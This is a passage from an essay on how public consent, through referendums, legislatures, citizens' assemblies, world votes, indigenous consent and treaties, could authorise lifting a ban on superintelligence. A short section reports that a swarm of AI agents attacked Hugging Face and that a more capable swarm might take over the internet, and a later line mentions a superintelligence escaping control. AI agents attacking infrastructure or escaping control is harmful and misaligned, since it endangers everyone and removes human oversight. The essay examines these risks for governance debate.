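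Nevada had less than 1% of the country's population and four of the 535 members of Congress. All four opposed the site. Legislators from other states were choosing between waste in Nevada and waste in places like their own, and most, unsurprisingly, chose Nevada. Their vote gave the nation's democratic permission, even though the people living closest to the danger had refused.

Nevada continued to resist, and in 2004 it won a court ruling that the government's radiation limits did not cover a long enough period. Its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007, which gave him great influence over the project's funding. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped paying for the work. The government had spent about $15 billion. It has since paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take their waste,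 and the site is still unlicensed. In 2012 a commission appointed by the administration recommended looking for communities that would agree to host the waste.

Critics of public-support conditions could call this another example of vetocracy, since one small state stopped a project that Congress had approved. Supporters could answer that Congress might have saved decades by finding a willing community at the start. Both arguments are plausible, but neither applies easily to superintelligence. Nevada could wear the project down because the work was slow and needed federal money every year. An AI company with its own money might finish within months of getting permission, before its opponents got to court.

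### Does a legislature speak for the public?

The best argument for letting legislators decide is that they can discover things a poll doesn't reveal. If 55% of people mildly favour a project and 45% are terrified of it, a referendum counts every vote equally. Legislators can notice that fear and seek terms both sides could accept, such as stricter safeguards or a slower timetable. They can also learn during debate that the proposal is worse than it sounded. The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

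But a majority of legislators may represent a minority of the public. In 2024 Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with 34% of the vote, and a British government can usually make its MPs vote as it wishes. The 26 least populous American states elect 52 of the 100 senators but have about 18% of the population.

Legislators also often depart from majority opinion on particular issues. In a 2012 paper, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with public opinion in each of the 50 American states. They reported that policy matched the majority view only about half the time, roughly as often as a coin toss would. In 2010 the economist John Matsusaka had found a match 59% of the time for a different set of ten policies, and the match was better in states where citizens can put laws on the ballot.

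Despite these findings, legislators might still follow public opinion on superintelligence. Lax and Phillips found a closer match on issues that got more attention, and a vote on superintelligence would get a great deal. Much of the mismatch also comes from legislatures failing to act. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy and reported in 2014 that even changes with 80% public support went through only about 43% of the time. With a ban in force, inaction would keep superintelligence illegal. The public would then be more likely to wait too long for superintelligence it wanted than to get superintelligence it had refused, unless lobbying by the companies changed this.

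British legislators acted against public opinion when they abolished hanging. Polls in the 1960s showed that most people wanted to keep it, and the British Social Attitudes survey did not find support for the death penalty below half until 2014. Many people now admire Parliament for this decision. But if legislators may overrule the public to end executions, they may also overrule it to permit superintelligence. Their vote would authorize it democratically without being good evidence of strong public buy-in.

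Legislators could reduce this problem by measuring support before they vote, as Britain did for mitochondrial donation. The law could require a representative survey on the specific proposal to be published before the debate. Legislators could still ignore the result, but they would have to do so openly. If the law also required a second legislative vote after an election, as Sweden does for constitutional amendments, voters could replace them before the permission took effect.

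## Citizens' assemblies as the deciding body

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose perhaps 100 people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them time and evidence, and ask them to advise or decide. Supporters hope that members will have time to study a proposal, as legislators do, while being more typical of the public than legislators usually are. A referendum is open to every voter, but few voters will spend months studying a proposal.

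### From the invitation to the vote

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 at the request of six House of Commons committees, followed the usual procedure for a citizens' assembly. Organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people offered to take part. A computer picked 110 of them at random, using quotas so that the group matched the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change. Over six weekends, the members heard from experts and campaigners who disagreed, talked in small groups where a facilitator kept confident speakers from taking over, and voted by secret ballot.

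The matching is necessary because most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusual. Suppose the public is evenly split on superintelligence, but 6% of supporters accept and only 4% of opponents do. Supporters would then make up 60% of the volunteers. Matching the group by age and education might not correct this bias. Organisers can correct it by asking volunteers for their opinion beforehand and seating each side in proportion to its share of the public, but they can only correct for differences they think to ask about.

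Even a perfect lottery can, by chance, select a panel that misrepresents the public. The arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem gives the probability that a panel fails to show a majority for yes, counting a tie as a failure, if each voter's chance of being right is replaced with the share of the public who would say yes after hearing the same evidence as the panel. The table gives this probability for panels of 15, 100 and 471 people, roughly the sizes of a Danish consensus conference, a 2021 global assembly on climate and a South Korean panel on nuclear power.

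| Panel size | 52% of the public would say yes | 55% would | 60% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 100 | 38% | 18% | 3% |
| 471 | 19% | 1.5% | less than 0.01% |

A panel of 100 is therefore reliable when the public leans clearly one way, but not much better than a coin toss when opinion is close. It can also make the dangerous mistake of giving permission that the public would refuse. If only 48% of the public would say yes, a majority of the panel would still say yes 31% of the time. Requiring 60 votes out of 100 reduces that to about 1%, but the panel would then refuse permission 46% of the time when 60% of the public would give it. A larger panel makes both mistakes less likely, but it requires more travel and more facilitators, and leaves each member less time to speak.

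### South Korea's panel on two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. But the reactors were already 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion, according to NEI Magazine. Moon left the decision to a panel of citizens and promised in advance to respect the result, Aju Daily reported. Construction stopped for three months in the meantime. The reactors' owner expected the delay to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

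According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), a state commission surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and then chose 500, taking account of the country's demographics. Participedia, an online database of public participation, records that 478 of them attended an orientation day in September. The commission later sent them a 70-page sourcebook. It wrote the first two chapters itself and let each side write one of the others. In mid-October the 471 remaining members spent three days listening to rival experts, questioning them and talking in small groups. The commission surveyed the members' opinions during the process.

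| When the commission asked | Resume construction | Cancel the reactors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final session | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

Both sides gained as undecided people made up their minds, but supporters of the reactors gained almost twice as much. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that 59.5% voted to resume construction when the commission asked members to choose a side. If informed opinion in the whole country had been evenly split, a random panel of 471 would have produced a majority that large for resuming only about once in 50,000 attempts.

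Moon kept his promise and let construction of the two reactors resume. A narrower majority of the panel, 53%, also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, and Moon went ahead with plans to phase it out. His successor dropped the phase-out after winning the 2022 election, five years after the panel's advice, but the decision to build the two reactors stood.

The Diplomat criticized the panel for deliberating too briefly and giving local residents too little voice. Ulsan, where the reactors stand, has about 2% of South Korea's population, so a random national panel of 471 would include only about 11 people from there. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* objects that citizens' panels usually consider new technologies that few people understand or have a stake in, whereas here a power company and its builders had a great deal to lose. A panel on superintelligence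 would face both difficulties, since few people understand the technology and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

Members also had to judge reactors that were nearly a third built, which made cancelling them look wasteful. A panel on superintelligence would have a freer choice if it met before a company had spent billions on development.

### Denmark's advisory model

Danish consensus conferences left the decision to politicians. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the 1980s, held the first one in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. In the usual format, about 15 lay people spent two weekends learning about a subject, writing their own questions and helping choose the experts who would answer them. They then questioned the experts in public and wrote a report on what they agreed on.

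The Board's panel of 15 gave members of parliament a record of what mattered to ordinary people once they knew the subject. The Board did not use the panel to measure public opinion, and a group that small would do so poorly, as the table of panel sizes shows. Members sometimes acted on the record. After the 1987 conference, parliament left genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme.

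However, governments can easily dismiss an advisory body. The government ended the Board's public funding in 2011, and the Board continues as an independent foundation. For the Statement's purposes, a consensus conference would be a good way to find out which safeguards people want before anyone drafts a proposal, but it could not show that the public supports the resulting proposal.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

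The idea of an assembly on AI got more attention once people in the industry began asking for a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown. He worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

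Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Altman made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

President Trump rejected these calls, but in five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026).

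Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that company heads can't slow down simply by agreeing to. The companies compete inside a larger race between the United States and China, and each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, as part of the solution.

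### Why they think a witness would help

Their argument depends on the stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave and catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts that the others will stay. Boris Babic and Brian Wong had applied the same game to competition between countries in Fortune in January 2026.

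Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from slowing down and 4 from racing. It should therefore slow down if *q* is above 40%, and neither country has to be forced if each trusts the other that much.

Now suppose that racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is more than the 10*q* from slowing down, whatever the value of *q*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice no matter what the rival does, so even complete trust that the rival will slow down won't prevent a race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from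 this game.

Which game the countries are playing depends on what their leaders believe about the danger. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because the race "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A president who expects to control superintelligence would value the lead more highly. Trump's remark to the United Nations about winning superintelligence suggests that he thinks it is worth racing for.

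Even in a stag hunt, trust has to be strong when there are many players. With seven players, counting both companies and governments, each needs the other six to hold back. If each of the six is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is only 26%. That is below the 40% needed in the example, so everyone races.

To build this trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that all parties find credible. Evaluators inside the companies could supply the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust people the companies brought in to judge them by limits the companies chose. Landemore and Tang think an assembly that reflected all of humanity would be easier to believe.

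This is plausible for choosing the limits but doubtful for checking them. A hundred citizens could not detect a secret training run, so they would have to trust the inspectors, just as governments would. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, similarly describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to saying how much risk a society should accept, but less suited to diagnosing a technical incident.

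### Who would sit in it, and with what power

Landemore and Tang had already recommended selection by lot in a 2023 essay with Andrew Sorota, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. A worldwide lottery is harder than a national one because there is no register of everybody alive. In an assembly of 100, each member would also represent about 82 million people, and a country of 5 million would have roughly a 6% chance of getting a seat.

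Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the joint proposal, describes how a global assembly might come about and what authority it would have. AI companies would begin by using their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Live online discussions would follow, and then local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, with the United Nations as its natural convener, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier results.

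The outcome would be a set of principles for AI with about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce them, but Landemore hopes that governments that ignored them would damage their reputations and be excluded from joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Restricting chips is closer to a sanction than to moral pressure, and someone who controls their supply would have to do it. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang also looks beyond voluntary commitments, citing the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of how shared rules break a deadlock.

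An assembly of this kind could lift or maintain a ban on superintelligence only if governments gave it that power by law or treaty. Writing for Democracy Without Borders in 2024, Landemore raised the idea of a global assembly that would replace or join OpenAI's board. That could have bound OpenAI directly, but not its competitors.

### Global assemblies that have met

In 2009, the Danish Board of Technology ran an early experiment in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy on the same day and voted on the same questions. But they met in separate national groups, so participants from different countries never had to persuade each other.

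The Global Assembly of 2021 brought people from different countries into the same discussion. Its organisers chose 100 points on the map by lottery, with densely populated places more likely to be picked. Local organisations near each point recruited 675 candidates in total, from whom 100 members were then selected by a second lottery designed to make the group resemble the world's population. Eighteen members lived in India and 18 in China. The assembly met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, and sent a declaration to the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but it had no formal part in the negotiations.

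European institutions have gone further in making such panels routine. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that ten European Citizens' Panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the EU. The largest exercise on digital technology that Landemore describes is Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which had nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries. Taiwan has held citizen forums on AI governance with AI-assisted moderation, according to The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*.

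None of these groups had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Plans for a global assembly on AI exist, but *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* gave no official dates because the assembly's backers were still building a coalition. A newer campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. There is good evidence that people from many countries can deliberate together, but none yet that governments would obey their decisions on an issue that governments care about as much as AI.

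### Who sets the question

Organisers can influence an assembly without cheating, because they write the question, choose the speakers and decide how much time each subject gets. The question "How fast should superintelligence arrive?" leaves out the option of never building it. If the question is "How can we prevent human extinction?", the assembly will hear little about potential benefits such as cures for disease.

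South Korea reduced this problem by letting each side write its own chapter of the sourcebook, and Denmark by letting members write the questions. Another safeguard would be to run two panels with different organisers and members. If 60% of the public would say yes after hearing the evidence, two random panels of 100 would both show a majority about 95% of the time, so disagreement would suggest that someone had biased one of them. Weinberg (2026) doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. This is especially worrying for Landemore's first stage, in which the companies' own chatbots would collect and summarise the public's views about those companies.

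### When governments ignore the answer

In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens to propose ways of cutting carbon emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". He later rejected several, and parliament significantly weakened others, which *Can democracy be improved with random selection?* criticizes. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

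Moon's promise was easier to keep because his panel had one question with two possible answers, while the French citizens produced 149 proposals. An assembly on superintelligence could also be given a single yes-or-no question, whether to approve a specific project. If a law forbade the government to lift the ban without that approval, the government could not legally ignore a no vote unless legislators changed the law.

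### Lafont on deferring to a panel

A law like that would worsen a more basic complaint, that people who were not selected never agreed to let the panel decide for them.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that even a perfectly fair lottery does not remove the complaint. The members' opinions resemble the public's when they first meet, but deliberation is supposed to change opinions, so they may no longer resemble the public's by the time of the vote. Everyone else must then obey a decision they may not agree with, made by people they did not choose and cannot remove. Lafont calls this blind deference. In South Korea, support for the reactors rose by 20 points among those who took part in the process, but most of the country's 51 million people had not taken part.

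Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that selection by lot is also a form of democratic representation, and a more equal one than election, because everyone has the same chance of serving. People already accept verdicts from juries they did not choose. This is a fair point about most decisions, but an assembly that approved superintelligence would put every person at risk and then disband. A jury decides only one defendant's case, and voters can remove legislators who make bad decisions.

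Lafont would keep these panels but use them to inform and challenge public debate, so that other citizens can examine a panel's reasons and decide whether they agree. Ireland has come close to this. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. The following year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work, with 68% and 74% voting against, although the government had changed the wording.

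In 2004, a 160-member citizens' assembly in British Columbia, Canada, backed a new voting system by 146 votes to 7, but the change also needed 60% support in a referendum. It fell short with 57.7% in 2005, and only 39% supported it in a second referendum in 2009. If these had been votes on lifting a ban on superintelligence, and the assembly's approval had been enough, 146 people could have committed everyone else to something the public would reject within five years. The referendum requirement would have kept the ban in place.

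## Whether one country's public can decide for the world

Voters can overrule a citizens' assembly, as they did in British Columbia, but people in other countries usually can't vote in the referendum. A superintelligence built in the United States would put all 8.2 billion people in the world at risk, and only about 340 million of them, or 4%, live there. Around 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If as many voted on superintelligence, 78 million could approve it, less than 1% of the people it would affect. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the expected number of deaths would be 820 million, about 786 million of them outside the United States.

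Other countries would do little better. India, the most populous, has 18% of the world's people, and Britain has less than 1%.

### Goodin's argument for a world electorate

The all-affected principle would let everyone at risk from superintelligence help decide whether to build it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if every American supported the project, the principle would still give people elsewhere a say.

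The political scientist Robert Dahl, who revived the idea in 1970, thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include. But he saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in US elections.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a vote should include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. He was responding to a puzzle, which Song (2012) explains in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. Suppose a city must put an airport either north or south of the centre, and only the people affected may vote. If it chooses the north, only northerners will hear the planes. So nobody knows who is affected until the city has decided, and the city can't decide until it knows who may vote. Goodin accepted that, in a connected world,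 his rule would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that it doesn't matter if a vote includes too many people, because those with no stake in the question would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. This holds only if people vote purely on their own interests, and many people have strong opinions about things that will never affect them.

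The case for a worldwide vote on superintelligence doesn't depend on Goodin's broad version of the principle, which implies that Danes should vote on bus routes in Peru, a result most readers find absurd. Everyone would face the risk if the answer were yes and lose the possible cures if it were no. Because the same people are affected either way, the puzzle about the airport doesn't arise. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, makes a more modest proposal, which would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, for matters that cross borders.

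### Objections to the all-affected principle

A woman who chooses between two suitors greatly affects the one she rejects, but he gets no vote. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, takes this example from Nozick and concludes that being affected usually matters to *how* people should decide, not to *who* should decide. The woman should consider the man's feelings, but the choice is hers. By the same reasoning, American officials could decide about superintelligence while giving proper weight to foreigners' lives.

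The comparison is weak in one respect, because a woman has a right to choose her husband but nobody has a similar right to expose strangers to a grave risk of death. It is also hard to trust officials to give that weight to people who can't vote them out. Valentini's stronger, more general point is that the right decision-makers are whoever would best protect values such as equality, peace and basic rights in the circumstances. A world vote that led to war would therefore be a poor way to respect people.

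Song objects that democracy needs, besides a fair count, citizens who listen to one another, sometimes give way in the expectation that others will do the same, and pay taxes to help people worse off than themselves. She thinks this takes a lasting community with a sense of solidarity, which a worldwide electorate, or one that changed with every question, would lack. She would therefore keep the electorate within the state.

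Solidarity would matter after a single vote on superintelligence, even though the vote itself would not need an electorate that stays together for decades. A world majority might vote yes because the developers had promised to share the wealth, and there would be no world government to make them keep the promise.

Others would give a say only to people whom a government coerces. By this test, foreigners get no say when the US government lets a company build superintelligence, because it isn't ordering them to do anything. They would get one if it enforced a ban abroad. It seems backwards to consult the world about a ban but not about a project that might kill everyone. However, the test might give foreigners a say in the project too, because a country that got superintelligence first might well use force to stop others from building their own.

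People also disagree about whether those with more at stake should have more votes. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares several ways of weighting votes. Equal votes are probably close enough for decisions about superintelligence, because everyone has a life to lose, though some have more to gain. Goodin also warns that people asked to state their own stakes would exaggerate them.

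The practical obstacles are larger. Many people live under governments that hold no free votes, and a world vote, like a global assembly, would have no register of voters. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) responds to those who call the idea unrealistic by pointing out that the major extensions of the vote came late within countries too. That is encouraging if there is a century to wait, but companies might build superintelligence within a few years.

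Even a perfect world vote would give small peoples almost no influence. The Saami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-west Russia, number perhaps 80,000 to 100,000. If everyone had a vote, at most about one in 80,000 votes would be Saami.

### Free, prior and informed consent

International practice already includes a way for a small people to decide for itself. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), governments and companies should ask indigenous peoples, in advance and without pressure, whether they accept or refuse projects that affect them. Each people decides collectively through its own institutions. FPIC therefore differs from a patient's consent to surgery, because no single member can block a project.

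One source is Convention 169, which the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted in 1989. It tells governments to consult indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Only about two dozen countries have ratified it, and Canada, Sweden and the United States are not among them. The other main source is the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a treaty. Article 19 covers laws and government measures that may affect indigenous peoples, and article 32 covers projects that affect their land. Both tell states to consult "in order to obtain" free, prior and informed consent.

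The Declaration doesn't define the phrase, as the Environmental Law Institute (2024) points out. A UN body of specialists set out what each word requires in the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018):

- *Free* means without threats, bribery or manipulation. The people also chooses its own representatives and helps to direct the process.
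- *Prior* means before any decision that lets the project proceed, starting while planners can still change the design, and with enough time to think.
- *Informed* means that the people gets accurate and understandable information about the project's size, pace, purpose, possible harms and reversibility.
- *Consent* means an explicit agreement. It must cover each phase of the project, with chances to review and renew it.

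### Whether a refusal is a veto

The words "in order to obtain" can mean that a state must get consent or only that it must sincerely try to. The Canadian Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that supports the Declaration, avoids the word "veto" because it suggests an absolute power that isn't balanced against other people's rights. The UN Expert Mechanism also thinks the argument about vetoes distracts from the purpose of consent. The Mechanism would let a state override a refusal only if the state proved that this was necessary and proportionate, and private profit would not be a good enough reason.

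Some courts have gone further, including Colombia's Constitutional Court, which requires consent when a project would displace an indigenous people, store toxic waste on its land, or put its existence at risk. A superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone would put every people's existence at risk.

Canadian courts have been less generous. The Kebaowek First Nation challenged a planned disposal site for low-level nuclear waste north-west of Ottawa, and a federal judge found that the regulator should have taken the UN Declaration into account. The regulator then reopened talks to seek the nation's consent, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Consultation with Kebaowek First Nation on the near surface disposal facility*. But in October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the original approval, which means a project in Canada can be built even if a First Nation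 refuses it. The court ruled that the Declaration does not automatically prevail over conflicting Canadian law, as Mach (2026) reported in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*.

### Canada's search for a willing host

Canada took more care in choosing a site for its most radioactive waste. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the nuclear industry funds, began looking for an underground site in 2010 and promised to build only where it found "informed and willing hosts". Twenty-two communities asked to learn more. By 2020 two areas in Ontario were left, and in each one a municipality and a First Nation would have to decide separately whether to host the site.

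In the northern area, the township of Ignace said yes in July 2024 and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation did in November. In the southern area, the municipality of South Bruce narrowly voted yes in October, but Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not answered by the time the NWMO chose a site, according to Sarnia News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024). The NWMO chose the northern site on November 28.

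Wabigoon Lake's vote approved only the next round of studies and assessments, not the repository itself, according to World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process*. The nation will also run its own review based on its laws and values, and the NWMO has agreed to comply with the conditions the nation sets, according to NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024).

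This is a good model of consent in stages, but the NWMO decided whom to ask. Eagle Lake First Nation lives about 80 kilometres downstream and regards the site as part of its traditional territory. Policy Options (2025) reports that the First Nation went to court because the NWMO refused to treat it as a host. The Assembly of First Nations, a national body, wanted the NWMO to get consent from every affected nation, including those along the transport routes and in the same watershed. If the NWMO had defined "affected" more widely, it might not have found a site.

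The federal government may also speed up the project. In September 2026 it gave notice that it might designate the repository a project of national interest, according to *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project* (Hutka, 2026). The nearby city of Dryden, which was also not one of the two hosts, voted in October to oppose the designation, according to *Canada* (nuclear-news, 2026).

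### The balloon that never flew from Kiruna

Like superintelligence, solar geoengineering could affect the whole planet. It is meant to cool the Earth by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A Harvard team planned a small experiment called SCoPEx and wanted to test its balloon over Kiruna, in the Saami homeland in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory that ran the project, says the test flight would have released no particles.

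The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, asked the team's advisory committee and the Swedish Space Corporation to cancel the flight. It mainly worried that the research might lead to a technology that could be catastrophic. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* also complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. At the end of March the space corporation called off the flight. Harvard abandoned the whole experiment in 2024.

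The Saami Council had no legal power to stop the flight. It succeeded because Sweden's state-owned space corporation chose to listen. The refusal also covered only one launch site, and one of the scientists said the team was considering moving the test to the United States, The Harvard Crimson reported. If another team had developed the technology there, the changes to the sky would have affected the Saami along with everyone else.

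Supporters of research could reasonably object that a harmless flight would have helped people find out whether geoengineering was dangerous, and Ball objected to a ban on superintelligence on similar grounds. But the Saami Council's reasoning had some merit, because a project is easier to stop before people have built careers and companies around it.

### The four words applied to superintelligence

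Countries could not freely consent to superintelligence today. A small country that relies on the United States for computer chips or military protection would think carefully before refusing an American project. It might also agree because it expected the project to go ahead anyway and wanted a share of the benefits. A global ban would reduce this pressure, because a country that refused would then prevent the system from being built rather than just lose its share.

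*Prior* is the easiest of the four to satisfy. Companies have already begun designing their systems and building data centres, so they have missed the earliest stage, when the UN Expert Mechanism would start consultation. But they can still ask before a final training run.

The standard fails most badly on the requirement that consent be *informed*. Engineers can tell Wabigoon Lake how deep the waste would lie and what kind of rock would surround it. Nobody can say with similar confidence how a superintelligence would behave or whether people could switch it off. Developers could share the rival forecasts, which put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, but a people that had heard both would still not know what it was accepting. It could give informed consent to smaller steps, such as a particular test with particular safeguards.

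*Consent* would work for those early steps. A country could agree to one stage, look at the results and refuse the next, as Wabigoon Lake can. It could not refuse after a superintelligence had escaped control.

### When one refusal binds everyone

If Ignace had refused to take Canada's nuclear waste, it would not have had to host it, and the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) could have kept talking to South Bruce. Free, prior and informed consent works well for local projects because a refusal protects the people who refuse and leaves others free to accept. But a public that refuses superintelligence is protected only if its refusal binds the whole world.

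If every country's public had to agree, Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, could keep superintelligence from the world's 8.2 billion. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is 0.99¹⁹³, or 14%. Agreement would be even less likely if every indigenous people were asked separately. The UN estimates that there are about 5,000 indigenous peoples, and even if each were 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would is 0.7%.

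Requiring every country's consent creates a holdout problem. Some of those that refused would be sincere, and others would be waiting for a better offer. Even a small country can win concessions by refusing. All 27 members of the European Union had to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, and in 2008 voters in Ireland, which had less than 1% of the EU's population, rejected it by 53% to 47%. The other governments offered guarantees on tax, military neutrality and other Irish concerns, and in 2009 Irish voters approved the same treaty with 67% in favour. The Irish got something they wanted and nobody overruled them, though a critic could call this blackmail by a tiny minority, or pressure on a small country to vote until it gave the right answer.

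If no single people can block the project, the rest of the world can put some peoples in mortal danger against their will. The UN Expert Mechanism's test for overriding a refusal is a sensible minimum. Under it, those who wanted to go ahead would have to prove that superintelligence was necessary for something more important than profit, and that safer tools could not achieve it.

Without a ban, one country's permission is enough to decide for everyone. Suppose five countries could build superintelligence and each independently has a 20% chance of allowing it. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though each would probably refuse. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Anyone who objects that Tuvalu might decide for the world has at least as much reason to object that the most reckless country able to build superintelligence can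 do so now.

### Treaty ratification as a middle course

Governments can already consent on their countries' behalf by ratifying a treaty. Each country follows its own constitutional rules for this. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree, and Ireland sometimes holds a referendum. A treaty normally imposes no duties on a country that has not joined it.

Suppose countries ratified a treaty that banned superintelligence and set conditions for lifting the ban. The treaty might require approval from two thirds of the 193 states, together containing two thirds of the world's people.

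| Who must say yes | Who could block superintelligence | Who could be overruled |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of American voters | About 78 million people | The other 96% of the world, and Americans who voted no |
| A majority in a world vote | Half the voters | Up to half the voters, including entire countries |
| Every state | Any state, however small | Minorities within each state |
| Two thirds of states, with two thirds of the people | China and India together, or the 65 smallest states | States with up to a third of the world's people, and minorities elsewhere |

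The two-thirds rule is an imperfect compromise because it would give small countries far more influence than their populations justify. The 65 smallest states together have about 1% of the world's population. But under the rule, no country could block or permit superintelligence alone.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a similar rule. Its members first try to reach a consensus when they want to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide for all of them, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. A country that loses the vote still agreed to this procedure when it joined.

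That gives a foreigner more than an American referendum does, but it falls short of consent to the risk itself. Ratifying governments would also speak for peoples within their borders who might disagree, including the Saami, who live in four countries. Article 19 suggests a partial remedy, since governments could seek those peoples' consent before ratifying or voting to lift the ban.

Negotiators would have to choose carefully which decisions needed unanimity. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them still haven't, so the treaty is not in force thirty years later. If a ban on superintelligence could not begin until every capable country had ratified it, developers could remain free to build it for just as long. It would be safer to let the ban begin with the countries willing to join, and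 to require broad agreement only for lifting it.

Countries that never joined the treaty could still build superintelligence, and members might leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that expected to lose a vote on superintelligence might likewise leave and build it, so the penalties for leaving would need to be heavy enough to deter a government hoping to dominate the world.

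## Public support under authoritarian governments

If governments voted on lifting a worldwide ban, some votes would come from countries where disagreeing with the government is dangerous. Such governments can also hold referendums, as Kazakhstan did on nuclear power in October 2024. The official results showed strong public support by almost any definition, but the authorities had detained and fined people who opposed the plan.

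### Kazakhstan's 71%

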